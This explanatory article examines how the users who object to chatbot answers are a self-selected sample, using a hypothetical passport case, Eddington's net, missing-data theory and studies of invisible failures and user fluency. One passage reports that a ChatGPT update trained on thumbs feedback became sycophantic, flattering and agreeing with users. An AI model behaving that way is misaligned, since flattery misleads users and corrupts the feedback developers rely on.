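# Selection effects in which users push back on AI answers

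## What pooled objections are meant to show

Users of AI chatbots sometimes dispute an answer by replying that a date is wrong, supplying the right one, or pressing the thumbs-down button. Developers such as OpenAI collect these objections to test their models and sometimes to train them. But the users who object are a small, self-selected share of those who receive answers. They can differ from the rest, so a developer who treats their objections as representative of a model's errors may draw the wrong conclusions.

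In a hypothetical case, 10,000 people ask a chatbot over one month how long their passports must stay valid for a trip to a certain country. The chatbot tells all of them three months beyond the date of entry, but the country requires six. Twelve people object. Seven press thumbs-down and write nothing, three type some version of "that's wrong", and two explain that the embassy's website gives six months. The developer, who does not know the rule either, has to decide whether the twelve objections are the ordinary grumbling that any answer attracts or the only sign of an error that reached all 10,000 people.

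### Forms of pushback

Pushback, or an objection, is any signal from a user that an answer is wrong or unsatisfactory. The main forms, all present in the passport case, are a challenge in words, a correction with a reason, and a thumbs-down. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) divides the objections that users type into a conversation more finely, using a scheme from Don-Yehiya and colleagues. A dissatisfied user may rephrase the request, point out that the reply was wrong, point out the mistake and say how to correct it, or ask for something the reply left out. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a label on the y-axis of a plot. The user alleges no error, but the request implies that the first plot fell short.

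These forms of pushback differ in how useful they are to a developer. A thumbs-down is easy to count, but it doesn't show whether the user found the answer false, too long, or simply unwelcome. A correction contains a claim that someone can check. Rephrasing is the most ambiguous, because the fault may lie in the user's first request, and Liu and colleagues note that such requests are often vague or incomplete. A broader definition of pushback therefore gives developers more objections to study, but a smaller share of them concern factual error.

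Objections also have to be recorded. A click on a button leaves an entry in a log, but a typed complaint stays in the text of a conversation until a person or a program labels it as a complaint. Pooled pushback is the set of recorded objections that a developer gathers from many users and conversations and treats as evidence about the model. A silent user is anyone who received an answer and left no recorded objection, whatever the reason. The 9,988 silent travellers include people who believed the answer, people who cancelled the trip, and perhaps someone the airline turned away at check-in who never opened the chatbot again.

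### Eddington's net

A selection effect is a distortion that arises because the process that produces the data favours some cases over others. In the best-known example, from *The Philosophy of Physical Science* (1939), the astronomer Arthur Eddington imagined an ichthyologist, a scientist who studies fish, who casts a net into the sea and examines the catch. The ichthyologist concludes that no sea-creature is less than two inches long and that all sea-creatures have gills. Both statements are true of the catch. An onlooker objects that the sea holds plenty of smaller creatures, which this net cannot catch. The ichthyologist replies with contempt that "what my net can't catch isn't a fish."

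In his review *Sir Arthur Eddington's The Philosophy of Physical Science*, the philosopher C. D. Broad explained that the fisherman may properly conclude a rule about the fish that this net can catch. Broad added that anyone who had looked at the mesh could have worked out the rule without examining any fish. Feedback channels are selective in the same way. If a chatbot shows its thumbs-down button only to signed-in users, every thumbs-down will come from a signed-in user, and the developer could have predicted this from the design of the page.

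Eddington had some sympathy for the ichthyologist. The net stood for the senses and intellect with which people observe nature, and physicists have no accepted way to verify claims about things that cannot be observed. A chatbot developer is in a different position, because the 9,988 silent conversations are in the company's logs and anyone with access can compare the answers with the embassy's rule. Eddington also remarked that a generalisation about catchable fish is of great importance to fishmongers, who have no interest in other fish. Some people inside a company have similarly limited needs. For example, a support team that wants to predict next week's complaints can use past complaints and ignore the silent users.

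The onlooker disputes only the claim about length. Whether the claim about gills would hold with a finer net depends on whether small creatures have gills too, which the ichthyologist cannot learn from this catch. Selection biases a result when whatever determines who gets into the sample is related to what the investigator wants to measure.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom retells the story in *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle* with a pond and a catch of a hundred fish, all longer than six inches. Bostrom points out that the catch would be good evidence that the pond held few small fish if the net had sampled at random from all the fish, but is no evidence at all if the net was too coarse to hold small ones. In *Observation selection theory and cosmological fine-tuning*, Bostrom (2014) gives a definition that fits pushback better than the net example does, because it also covers instruments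 that sample a whole population unevenly. Any of the travellers who stayed silent could have objected, but a traveller with the embassy's page open in another window was far more likely to.

Bostrom's standard example of selection bias is a poll by the American magazine *Literary Digest*, which forecast a large win for Alf Landon in the 1936 presidential election. Franklin Roosevelt won in a landslide. The magazine had taken its addresses mainly from telephone books and car registries, and many of Roosevelt's poorer supporters had neither a telephone nor a car. Differences between the people who replied and those who did not made the error worse. George Gallup predicted the result correctly with a sample one thousandth the size. Pushback on AI answers can also produce a very large sample. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), the announcement of a new default model for ChatGPT, puts ChatGPT's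 regular users in the hundreds of millions, so objections will be numerous even if few users object. Collecting more objections reduces the error that comes from chance but not the error that comes from selection.

### Satisfaction, error rates and single answers

Whether the skew matters depends on what the developer is trying to learn. For example, the developer may want to know how satisfied users are, how often answers are wrong, or whether one particular answer is wrong.

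Users may like a wrong answer or dislike a correct one. A traveller whose passport has four months left will be glad to read, wrongly, that three are enough. The true answer would have been a disappointment and might have earned a thumbs-down. In 2025, OpenAI published a post about a ChatGPT update that had made the model sycophantic, or too ready to flatter and agree. The company had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an additional reward signal, a score that training pushes a model to raise. OpenAI wrote that this signal was often useful because "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong." That is a reasonable reading of a single click, but the problem can as easily be tone or length as a factual error. OpenAI came to believe that this change and others made at the same time had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

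To measure satisfaction, a developer needs a sample that includes satisfied and dissatisfied users in their true proportions, but objections come almost entirely from dissatisfied users. Adding thumbs-up clicks helps only to the extent that satisfied users are as likely to click as dissatisfied ones.

Measuring how often answers are wrong requires a different sample, one in which wrong answers are as common as they are among all answers. Suppose that in the same month another 40,000 people ask the chatbot about passports for other countries, and eight of them object to the answers. The developer now has 20 objections to 50,000 answers. That total is equally consistent with 10,000 wrong answers that hardly anyone noticed, 100 wrong answers given to unusually alert travellers, or no wrong answers and 20 people who had misremembered the rules. Dividing 20 by 50,000 gives the objection rate,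 but the developer cannot work out the error rate from it without knowing how readily users object.

For the third purpose, finding out whether one particular answer is wrong, a single objection can be enough. The two travellers who cited the embassy may be highly untypical, since few people read embassy websites, but this does not matter, because the developer can follow their objection to the embassy's page, confirm the error there and correct the answer. One instance establishes that an error exists, however it came to light, while working out the share of answers that are wrong requires either all the answers or a fair sample of them. If no one had objected, the developer would still have had no grounds for thinking the answer correct.

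OpenAI tests new models on conversations that users flagged for factual errors, but does not use the results to estimate everyday error rates. The system card for GPT-6 Astra (2026), the document on testing and safety that accompanies the model, describes one such test, which uses flagged ChatGPT conversations with earlier models. The testers record whether the new model's reply contains any error, and separately whether it repeats the one the user flagged. OpenAI expects error rates in this test to be much higher than in everyday use and tells readers not to take them for the everyday rate. The card for an earlier model, GPT-5.6, likewise described the flagged conversations as "not a representative slice of all production traffic", where production traffic means real users' conversations with the product.

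Testers use such a set because it is skewed. If one answer in a hundred contained an error, they would have to go through about 10,000 random conversations to collect a hundred errors, but users who flag mistakes have already done much of that searching. However, the set holds only the kinds of error that users notice and bother to report, so it would never include a false passport rule that every traveller believed. The check for repeated errors also depends on the user who flagged the error being right.

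### Objection rates and missing feedback

Two quantities govern how pooled objections relate to errors. The objection rate on wrong answers, written *h*, is the chance that a user who received a wrong answer objects on record. The objection rate on right answers, *g*, is the chance that a user who received a right answer does so. In the passport case let the 40,000 answers about other countries all be correct, so that the eight people who disputed them were mistaken. Then

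*h* = 12 / 10,000 = 0.12 per cent

*g* = 8 / 40,000 = 0.02 per cent

This arithmetic requires knowing which answers were wrong, which is what the developer hoped to learn from the objections. The developer sees only the combined total of 20 objections, not the two rates. Both rates are also averages and may hide large differences between users. A travel agent who handles passports every day might dispute the wrong answer half the time, while a first-time traveller might almost never dispute it.

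Each user who reads an answer forms a verdict on it, or would if asked, but most of these verdicts are missing from the record. In 1976 the statistician Donald Rubin classified missing data by what determines the chance that a value is absent. Stef van Buuren's *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* explains the classes with the example of a weighing scale that fails to give a reading more often on a soft surface than on a hard one. If someone has noted the surface each time, and failures on any one surface are random, the readings are "missing at random", meaning that the chance of a value being absent depends only on things the analyst can observe. The term is awkward because the gaps do follow a pattern. Data are "missing completely at random" when the gaps are pure luck, as when the scale's battery runs out.

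Data are missing not at random when the chance of a gap depends on something the analyst hasn't observed, often the quantity under study. Van Buuren gives the example of a poll that measures how strongly people feel about an issue, in which people with weaker opinions reply less often.

Either pattern could have produced the passport feedback. Suppose the chatbot's phone app hides the thumbs buttons in a menu, so phone users leave feedback half as often as desktop users, whatever they think of the answer. If the developer records which device each person used, the verdicts are missing at random, and giving each phone user's verdict double weight would correct the imbalance. But if annoyed users are more likely to click than contented ones on every device, weighting by device won't correct for that.

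Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, take the second pattern to be the normal condition of ratings on AI answers, since people tend to leave feedback when something has delighted them or, far more often, when something has broken. They write *Y* = 1 for an answer that a human would rate satisfactory, *Y* = 0 for one that a human would not, and *R* = 1 when the user leaves explicit feedback of either kind. Their premise is that

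P(*R* = 1 | *Y* = 0) > P(*R* = 1 | *Y* = 1)

or in words, that feedback is more likely after an unsatisfactory answer than after a satisfactory one. The inequality resembles the statement that *h* is larger than *g*, but the two concern different things. *Y* records whether a person would be satisfied, and *h* and *g* depend on whether the answer was right. The travellers who were pleased with the three-month rule count as *Y* = 1 although the answer they received was wrong.

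Morandi and Viswanathan also state the convenient alternative assumption that, among answers on the same topic, whether users leave feedback is unrelated to how good the answer was. This is missingness at random with topic as the observed trait, and they call it a strong assumption. A developer cannot test it on the recorded feedback alone, because the test would need the judgments of people who left none. For data missing not at random, van Buuren recommends finding out more about why the values are missing, or recalculating the result under several assumptions about the missing values to see how much it changes. With a chatbot, the direct way to find out more is to ask some of the silent users or check a sample of their conversations.

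## From a wrong answer to a recorded objection

In the passport case, 12 of the 10,000 travellers who received the wrong rule objected on record, which made *h* 0.12 per cent. The other 9,988 did not all stay silent for the same reason. A user who has received a wrong answer adds to the pooled objections only after noticing the error, caring about it, choosing to speak instead of leaving, and using a channel that someone counts. The objection rate on wrong answers is the product of the chances of getting through these steps:

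*h* = P(notice) × P(care | notice) × P(speak | care) × P(counted | speak)

The vertical bar means "given that". For example, P(care | notice) is the chance that a user who has noticed the error cares about it. The chances have to be conditional because the steps are related. A traveller who flies next week is more likely than others to look up the rule and to mind that the chatbot got it wrong.

Suppose the four chances are 0.3, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5. Then

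*h* = 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.03

or 3 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show how an error that nearly a third of users notice can produce very few objections. For 1,000 users who receive a wrong answer, the losses are as follows.

| Step | Chance | Users remaining | Users lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the error | 0.3 | 300 | 700 believe the answer |
| Care about it | 0.5 | 150 | 150 shrug it off |
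| Speak | 0.4 | 60 | 90 leave or fix the problem alone |
| Use a counted channel | 0.5 | 30 | 30 complain where no one is counting |

Of the 970 silent users, 270 knew that the answer was wrong, nine times as many as the 30 whose objections were recorded. A developer who sees only the 30 cannot tell at which step the others dropped out. If *h* falls from 3 to 1.5 per cent after an update, the reason may be that the new errors are harder to spot, or that a designer moved the thumbs-down button into a menu.

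### Noticing the error

To notice an error, a user needs some knowledge of the subject, a second source, or a result that visibly fails, such as code that won't run. A general suspicion of AI is not enough, because knowing that chatbots make mistakes does not tell a traveller that the three-month rule is one of them. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. Seventy per cent said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. About three-quarters of those who answered a question about checking said that they check its output at least some of the time, which could include people who check only one answer in fifty.

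Experiments give a better idea of how often people catch a particular error. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) describes one in which 398 participants each evaluated four flawed passages. Those who used a standard chatbot detected and correctly classified 38 per cent of the flaws. They correctly classified 78 per cent of the flaws they detected, which implies that they detected about half. Participants whose interface made them engage with the task before it unlocked the AI correctly classified 90 per cent of the flaws they detected, but they still detected only about half. All the participants were explicitly asked to judge the passages, so people who are trying to get something done probably notice fewer flaws. Classification also affects the kind of pushback a developer receives, because a user who senses that something is wrong can press thumbs-down but needs to know what is wrong to write a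 useful correction.

An AI's answer can make its own errors harder to notice. Wharton Executive Education (2026) describes an experiment in which Shaw and Nave gave people problems from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose tempting first answers are wrong. One group worked alone, while the other could consult a chatbot that, unknown to them, gave either the correct answer or a confident-sounding wrong one. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, participants who opened the chat followed wrong advice about 80 per cent of the time. People working alone solved about 46 per cent of the problems, but accuracy fell to roughly 31 per cent when the chatbot gave wrong advice. Some participants therefore accepted errors they would probably have avoided on their own. Access to the chatbot also made them more confident, even when its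 advice was wrong, and confident users have little reason to object.

An answer that looks finished may have a similar effect. *The AI Fluency Index*, a report by Anthropic (2026), covers 9,830 conversations, each with several exchanges, on the company's chatbot, Claude.ai, during one week in January 2026. A model marked whether each conversation showed each of 11 behaviours, such as questioning Claude's reasoning. In about an eighth of the conversations, Claude produced an artifact, such as code, a document or an app. Users in these conversations gave more direction and were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal. But they were less likely to question the reasoning (by 3.1 points), check facts (by 3.7) or identify missing context (by 5.2).

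Anthropic considers several explanations, which affect different steps in the chain. Users may treat work that looks finished as finished, and so notice fewer errors. Factual precision may matter less in such tasks, for example when designing a user interface, so users have less to object to and less reason to care. Or users may check the artifact elsewhere, by running the code or showing the draft to a colleague. In that case they may notice as many errors as anyone else, but the conversation doesn't record it. The data cannot separate these explanations, so the drop in questioning does not prove that users had become less careful.

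The report's largest contrast is between users who refined their work over several exchanges, as happened in 85.7 per cent of the conversations, and those who accepted the first reply and moved on. The first group was 5.6 times more likely to question Claude's reasoning and four times more likely to identify missing context. Anthropic notes that this is a correlation. Part of it may come from the method, because the model recorded only whether a behaviour occurred, and longer conversations give it more chances to occur. Either way, objections in the text will come disproportionately from people who stay to rework an answer.

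### Speaking or leaving

Users let many errors pass because objecting takes more effort than putting up with the error. For *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people, 11 of them experienced users of conversational AI, about what they do when a conversation goes wrong. One said it was quicker to accept a mediocre reply and fix it by hand than to keep prompting. Another described reviewing the output as "more of a gut check". Someone who fixes a reply without objecting has noticed the error and may care about it a great deal, but leaves no objection on record.

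*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, a Stanford study by Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), examined 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from April and May 2026. A model sorted them by the stakes of the task and by the user's main way of engaging with the output. Conversations averaged 6.5 turns when the task had no lasting consequences and 12.4 when the stakes were highest, while the share of users who accepted the output as it was fell from 21 to 13 per cent. But criticism with requests for specific changes was most common, at 18 per cent, in internal work of moderate importance. In the highest-stakes tasks, more users asked for explanations. For example, someone about to sign a contract may spend an hour asking what a clause means without telling the AI that it was wrong.

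A user who does care can also leave. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to an unsatisfactory firm or organisation. Exit means customers stop buying or members quit, and voice means they complain to management or another authority. *Effective Voice* (2020), an article on online communities that draws on the book, stresses that people can do both. It also explains the role of loyalty, which in Hirschman's words "holds exit at bay and activates voice".

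Most chatbot users can easily leave when an answer is wrong. Some of the people Sharma and colleagues interviewed would start a new chat, and others would take the question to a competing model. One stopped giving feedback if the AI "gets basic things wrong more than twice". Objecting takes effort and may not help. In *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), a study of novices who made charts with ChatGPT, participants who noticed a problem could not always fix it, and one found that a small adjustment "completely wrecked the entire chart". A thumbs-down helps the user even less, since any improvement will probably come too late for the task at hand.

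People who permanently stop using an AI product no longer object to its answers. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied 372 software developers who used an AI coding assistant inside Google. Those whose messages were more negative in one four-week period were somewhat less likely to use the assistant at all in the next four weeks. The correlation was only 0.15, and developers stop using tools for many reasons. But if the pattern is general, a product can receive fewer complaints because its most dissatisfied users have left, even though its answers are no better.

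Users have more reason to protest when leaving would not get them what they want. In August 2025 OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, which some ChatGPT users had become attached to. No competitor could offer them the same model, and some campaigned online for its return. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analyses 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o from nine days that month, during which OpenAI brought the model back as an option. The posts came from 381 accounts, an average of nearly four each. These users objected to a product decision rather than to wrong answers, but in both cases a large number of complaints may reflect how strongly a few people feel and how hard it is for them to leave, as well as how many people are affected.

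### Reaching a channel that someone counts

Users may complain about an answer in their next message without using the rating buttons. The Google developers studied by Nam and colleagues could rate each reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Over nine weeks they sent about 36,000 messages and rated only about 200 replies, or 0.6 per cent. A language model that analysed the wording of their messages classed about 7 per cent as negative towards the preceding reply and 1 per cent as positive, or roughly 2,900 messages in total. Only 32 of the replies that drew these reactions also had a thumbs rating, so a count of clicks alone would have missed about 99 per cent of the reactions that users put into words.

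That comparison relies on a model to classify tone. When two of the researchers checked samples by hand, the model's labels matched theirs in 75 per cent of cases overall and 85 per cent of those it had classed as negative. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that negative wording, like a thumbs-down, measures satisfaction rather than error.

The design of feedback buttons affects both how many users respond and what they say. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, about six months after its launch. They sought out people who had given feedback, so the survey cannot show how common feedback was. Of the respondents, 76 per cent had used the thumbs buttons and 63 per cent had rated a regenerated reply, but only 29 per cent had written comments. Among the 78 who had used none of these features, the most common reason, given by 35 per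 cent, was not knowing the option existed.

At launch, OpenAI invited free-form reports of possible harms and offered prizes for them. In 2023, clicking either thumb opened a text box, with checkboxes based on whether the reply was helpful, honest and harmless. By May 2024, users who pressed thumbs-down saw a list of preset categories instead. Cooper and Zafiroglu argue that these changes narrowed what users could contribute. Users could raise social or ethical concerns in the text box, but this was the least common of the listed motives for writing, well behind improving the system's performance.

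Buttons make it easier to object, so they probably raise *h*, but each objection then carries less information. In the version that Cooper and Zafiroglu examined, users also could not change their feedback after sending it. If a traveller gave the passport answer a thumbs-up on Monday and the airline turned them away on Friday, the thumbs-up would stay on record as an endorsement of a wrong rule.

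Lack of awareness was still a problem in the more recent interviews by Sharma and colleagues, where inexperienced users often abandoned a failing conversation because they did not know they could give feedback. One said that ChatGPT "never asked me to".

### How many failures leave a trace

Sharma and colleagues cite a count in which 38,992 of about a million ChatGPT conversations, or just under 4 per cent, contained feedback. The million include all the conversations in which nothing was wrong, so this share is not an estimate of *h*. To estimate how many failures go unreported, researchers have to find the failures without relying on users' complaints.

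Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, attempted this with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish their conversations without names. Potts and Sudhof excluded immediate refusals and conversations with explicit or adversarial content, drew 100,000 of the remaining English-language conversations at random, and had an AI model label them. The model labeled 62,557 as containing some kind of failure.

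- In 7,632 of these (12 per cent) the failure was visible. The user corrected the AI, showed frustration, repeated the request or reacted in some other overt way.
- In 49,368 (79 per cent) it was invisible, meaning that something had gone wrong but the user gave no overt sign of it.
- In 5,557 (9 per cent) the result was mixed, because the user reacted to some problems and missed others.

The model covered every conversation in the sample, so no typed complaint was missed because it was made outside a counted channel. The 21 per cent of failures that were visible or mixed therefore correspond roughly to the first three steps of the chain, which together came to 6 per cent in the invented example. The match is loose because Potts and Sudhof count both wrong answers and replies that miss what the user wanted as failures.

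The invisible failures fall into eight patterns, and one conversation can show several. In the "confidence trap", the AI states something false with unwarranted certainty and the user accepts it without noticing the error. In the "silent mismatch", the AI answers a somewhat different question from the one the user meant, and neither side remarks on it. The most frequent pattern is the "walkaway", in which the conversation stops with the user's goal unmet and no complaint. Each of these three patterns was more common than visible failure. But walkaways are hard to interpret, as acknowledged in the instructions to the labelling model ("the absence of a signal IS the signal"). The user may have noticed the problem and left, noticed nothing, or got enough from an imperfect reply.

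Visible failures were most over-represented in software development. Potts and Sudhof say this is because mistakes in code are easy to verify and many of the users are experts who will push back. They suggest worrying more about fields with few visible failures, where users may be missing the errors.

The reliability of the 79 per cent figure depends partly on how the conversations were labelled. Three AI models first tagged each conversation with signals, such as a factual error by the AI or user frustration. Claude Opus 4.6 then assigned the final labels from a summary of these tags, without seeing the conversation. Potts and Sudhof chose this method because it produced the most agreement between Opus and a second model, GPT-5.4. The two models agreed on 94 per cent of the failure labels when they worked from the summaries, compared with 86 per cent when they read the conversations.

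Both models worked from the same summary, so they would have agreed even where it was wrong, and their agreement doesn't establish accuracy. They agreed less on the individual tags. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.49 for the factual error tag and 0.55 for the missed intention tag. Potts and Sudhof did read conversations themselves to develop the categories, and they argue that a model much stronger than the ones in WildChat can reliably spot those models' failures. That is plausible for plain factual mistakes, but less so for judging whether a user who didn't object had got what they came for.

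The larger problem is that 63 per cent of the conversations consist of a single message from the user and a single reply. These conversations have no later message in which the user could object, so almost any failure in them will count as invisible. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at conversations with more than one user message, the invisible share of failures fell from 79 to 50 per cent. Their figures suggest that single-message conversations account for most of the invisible failures, although they conclude the opposite from this drop. If half the failures in the longer conversations were invisible, those conversations had at most 13,189 invisible failures, because the entire sample had only that many visible and mixed ones. That leaves about 36,000 of the 49,368 invisible failures, nearly three-quarters, in single-message conversations. They also report a lower failure rate, 41.7 per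 cent, for a smaller sample of single-message conversations, and that rate would give about 26,000, which is still more than half.

A developer who waits for complaints will not hear from these users, and can tell little from their silence about why they did not object. Some believed the answer, and others may have opened a new chat to try again. The 50 per cent figure is the better guide to how often users who keep talking to the AI let a failure pass. It is also biased, because people who stay in a conversation may do so to correct something.

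The same limitation affects an attempt to update the result. Potts and Sudhof took 2,000 single-message conversations from WildChat and had four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answer the original requests. The failure rate fell from 41.7 per cent to under 10 per cent, and the great majority of the remaining failures were again invisible. The fall is good evidence of improvement, although Opus labelled its own replies and those of comparable models, and may share some of their blind spots. The finding about invisibility is much weaker, because the people who wrote the requests never saw the new replies and so could not object to them.

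In the Stanford study, Shao and colleagues found friction in 49.7 per cent of conversations, and in 78.7 per cent of those the user took active steps to recover. These users seem much more vocal, but the study defines friction broadly, as anything that slows a user's progress, including vague requests, misunderstandings and incorrect outputs. The user caused the friction in 19.4 per cent of cases, the model in 38.6 per cent, and both in the remaining 42 per cent, typically because the model misread an underspecified request. Hallucination, the invention of false content, accounted for only 8.3 per cent.

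The two results are compatible because they are shares of different things. Potts and Sudhof start from all the failures their model could find and ask how many drew a reaction. Shao and colleagues start from conversations in which a model detected friction, and a user's reaction is often what makes friction detectable. Suppose 100 conversations contain a failure and 25 of them show signs of trouble in the text, mostly because the user responded to it. If users try to correct the problem in 20 of the 25, the recovery rate is 80 per cent, yet 80 of the 100 failures drew no reaction. A traveller who believed the three-month rule would be among those 80, and a model that also did not know the correct rule would detect no friction.

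The selection is only partial, because Shao and colleagues' question to the model mentions incorrect outputs, which the model could flag even if the user had said nothing. How often it did so is unknown, since the researchers saw only totals and never the conversations, to protect privacy. Anthropic (2026), which ran the analysis for them, says that the results are sensitive to how a question is worded and that errors are hard to catch when no one can read the underlying text. The researchers had tested each question on ten conversations from WildChat, which has a larger share of casual and creative use than Claude's traffic. The model's answers initially matched their own 56 per cent of the time, and they revised the questions until all the answers matched. Because they revised the questions using these same examples, the perfect score is weak evidence about a quarter of a million other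 conversations.

Some active recoveries are not objections, such as pasting in a file that the AI could not open, asking a follow-up question or pressing the AI to drop a refusal. Outright rejection of the output was the main form of engagement in only 1 to 2 per cent of conversations at every level of stakes. But that figure understates how often users object, because each conversation received only one label, and a conversation in which the user corrected a mistake and carried on would usually receive a different one.

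Some dissatisfied users keep talking without giving any sign that a classifier can find. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) studied 107 ChatGPT conversations in which users had marked the replies that dissatisfied them. Of the 824 user messages, 17.8 per cent came straight after such a reply, and the researchers tested whether various models could identify them. On a scale where guessing scores 17.8 and perfect detection 100, the best method scored about 33, and GPT-5.1, working from the user's message alone, scored about 26. The dataset is small, but it covers people who noticed something they disliked and then wrote another message. Users who close the window are even harder to detect. Shao and colleagues counted a restart only if it took place within the same chat, so their figures do not count a user who gave up and left as having tried again.

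## Skill, confidence and motive in who objects

Some users are far more likely than others to object to the same wrong answer, partly because they are more skilled at working with AI. These fluent users refine their requests and examine the output, so they have a better chance than novices of catching a mistake. But they also attempt harder tasks, which give the AI more chances to fail. Either difference could explain why more objections come from fluent users, and a count of objections is not enough to tell which one does.

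### The fluency paradox

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, tried to measure both effects. They used WildChat, as they had for their count of invisible failures, and drew 1,000 English-language conversations at random from each of the 27 months from May 2023 to July 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked the conversations for 17 signs of fluency, such as refining a request over several exchanges, and seven signs of its absence, such as passively accepting the output. It then rated the user's fluency as high, moderate, low or minimal. Other models labelled the failures using the earlier paper's method.

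Potts and Sudhof excluded two unusual batches of conversations that would have skewed their main analysis, which covers 20,969 conversations. In the first batch, of 4,335 conversations, people used versions of a viral recipe for writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney, and the model rated almost all of these users as moderately fluent. The second batch, of 1,654, seems to have come from a bot connected to a group chat for the game Blockman Go, and the model rated most of these as minimally fluent.

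Something went wrong in 64 per cent of the conversations with the most fluent users and 24 per cent of those with the least fluent. The failure was visible in 59 per cent of the first group's failed conversations and 12 per cent of the second's. Multiplying the two gives the share of all conversations with a visible failure:

High fluency: 0.64 × 0.59 = 0.38

Minimal fluency: 0.24 × 0.12 = 0.03

A 2.7-fold difference in failures therefore becomes a 13-fold difference in visible failures. The percentages give the following numbers for 1,000 conversations in each group.

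| | High fluency | Minimal fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a failure | 640 | 240 |
| Visible | 378 | 29 |
| Mixed | 121 | 6 |
| Invisible | 141 | 205 |

The least fluent users had fewer failures overall but more invisible ones. A developer who counted only visible failures would conclude that the AI rarely failed these users.

Part of the difference in failures comes from task complexity, which averaged 3.1 on a five-point scale for the most fluent users and 1.5 for the least fluent. The definition of failure also matters, because a conversation counts as failed if anything in it went wrong, even if the user later fixed some of it. Fluent users were more likely to partly recover in this way.

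When Potts and Sudhof used regression models to control for task complexity, conversation length and subject area, each step up the four-level fluency scale raised the odds of a conversation without failures by about 12 per cent. Fluent users' higher failure rate therefore seems to reflect what they attempt and how long they keep at it. Among the 6,917 conversations with a failure, each step up the fluency scale roughly doubled the odds that the failure was visible. Each extra point of complexity cut those odds by more than a third, so failures are harder to see in difficult work, even though the people who do such work are better at seeing them.

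The study's main weakness is that it can count the same behaviour twice. A user who writes "no, use the third column" is refining the output, which is a sign of fluency, and correcting the AI, which makes the failure visible. The labels therefore create some of the link between fluency and visibility. The regression controls for the number of fluent behaviours in a conversation but not their type. Someone who asks a single question and leaves can neither refine nor object, and will tend to rank low on both fluency and visibility. Still, the labelling seems unlikely to explain the entire fivefold difference in visibility (59 against 12 per cent), so visible failures probably don't reflect the two groups' failures in the right proportion.

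Potts and Sudhof write of fluent users, but the ratings describe conversations. Someone who works hard on a spreadsheet and later asks an idle question about a film could count as fluent the first time and as a novice the second, so some apparent differences between people may be differences between occasions. Fluency is also different from frequency of use, since a daily user may accept every answer.

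### Knowing the subject

Potts and Sudhof did not measure users' knowledge of the subject, which is different from skill with AI. A border official trying a chatbot for the first time would spot the false three-month rule at once, but a traveller who writes excellent prompts and knows nothing about passports might miss it.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closer to measuring knowledge of the subject. It covers about 400,000 sessions that about 235,000 people had with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs software. Claude rated each user's expertise at the task in hand, so a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language would count as a novice. When a session ran into trouble, 19 per cent of novices abandoned it, meaning the session failed without producing a line of code, compared with 5 to 7 per cent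 of everyone else. These rates compare sessions of the same kind, value, month and subject.

Novices are therefore more likely to drop out of the record even after a problem has become obvious. As in the Stanford study of friction, the evidence of trouble came partly from users' own reactions, so this study may have missed novices who were satisfied with broken code. The true difference may therefore be larger. However, the expertise rating has the same flaw as the fluency rating, because Claude based it partly on whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way round.

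The study also found that managers had the highest rate of verified success in sessions that produced code, slightly above software engineers. Anthropic notes that explicit confirmation from the user counts as evidence of success, and that managers may be more likely to say when they have got what they asked for. People in occupations that involve giving feedback could likewise be overrepresented among users who object.

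Potts and Sudhof acknowledge that even expert users can slip into accepting AI output uncritically. They cite, among other work, a 2025 survey of knowledge workers by Lee and colleagues.

### Confidence and trust

A user may doubt an answer because they are confident in their own knowledge or because they distrust the AI. The difference matters to a developer because distrust can lead people to reject right answers along with wrong ones. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, tested this by giving 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, which was wrong for three randomly chosen questions and right for the rest. Participants could search the web or use other AI tools, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

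| Participants who... | Chatbot wrong | Chatbot right |
|---|---|---|
| were more confident in their own answer | rejected its answer more often | showed no clear difference |
| thought the question harder for a chatbot | rejected its answer more often | rejected its answer more often |
| trusted chatbots more | accepted its answer more often | accepted its answer more often |
| felt more familiar with the topic | accepted its answer more often | accepted its answer more often |

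If people objected whenever they rejected an answer, confidence would raise *h*, the objection rate on wrong answers, and leave *g*, the rate on right answers, about the same. Doubting the chatbot would raise both. An increase in doubt of one standard deviation multiplied the odds of choosing the correct answer by about 2.5 when the chatbot was wrong, but cut them by almost four-fifths when it was right, which is a larger effect.

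The gain was small partly because rejecting a wrong answer is easier than finding the right one. Each question had four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong choice could still pick another wrong one. Users' corrections carry the same risk. For example, a traveller may correctly reject a three-month rule but wrongly say the true figure is four months.

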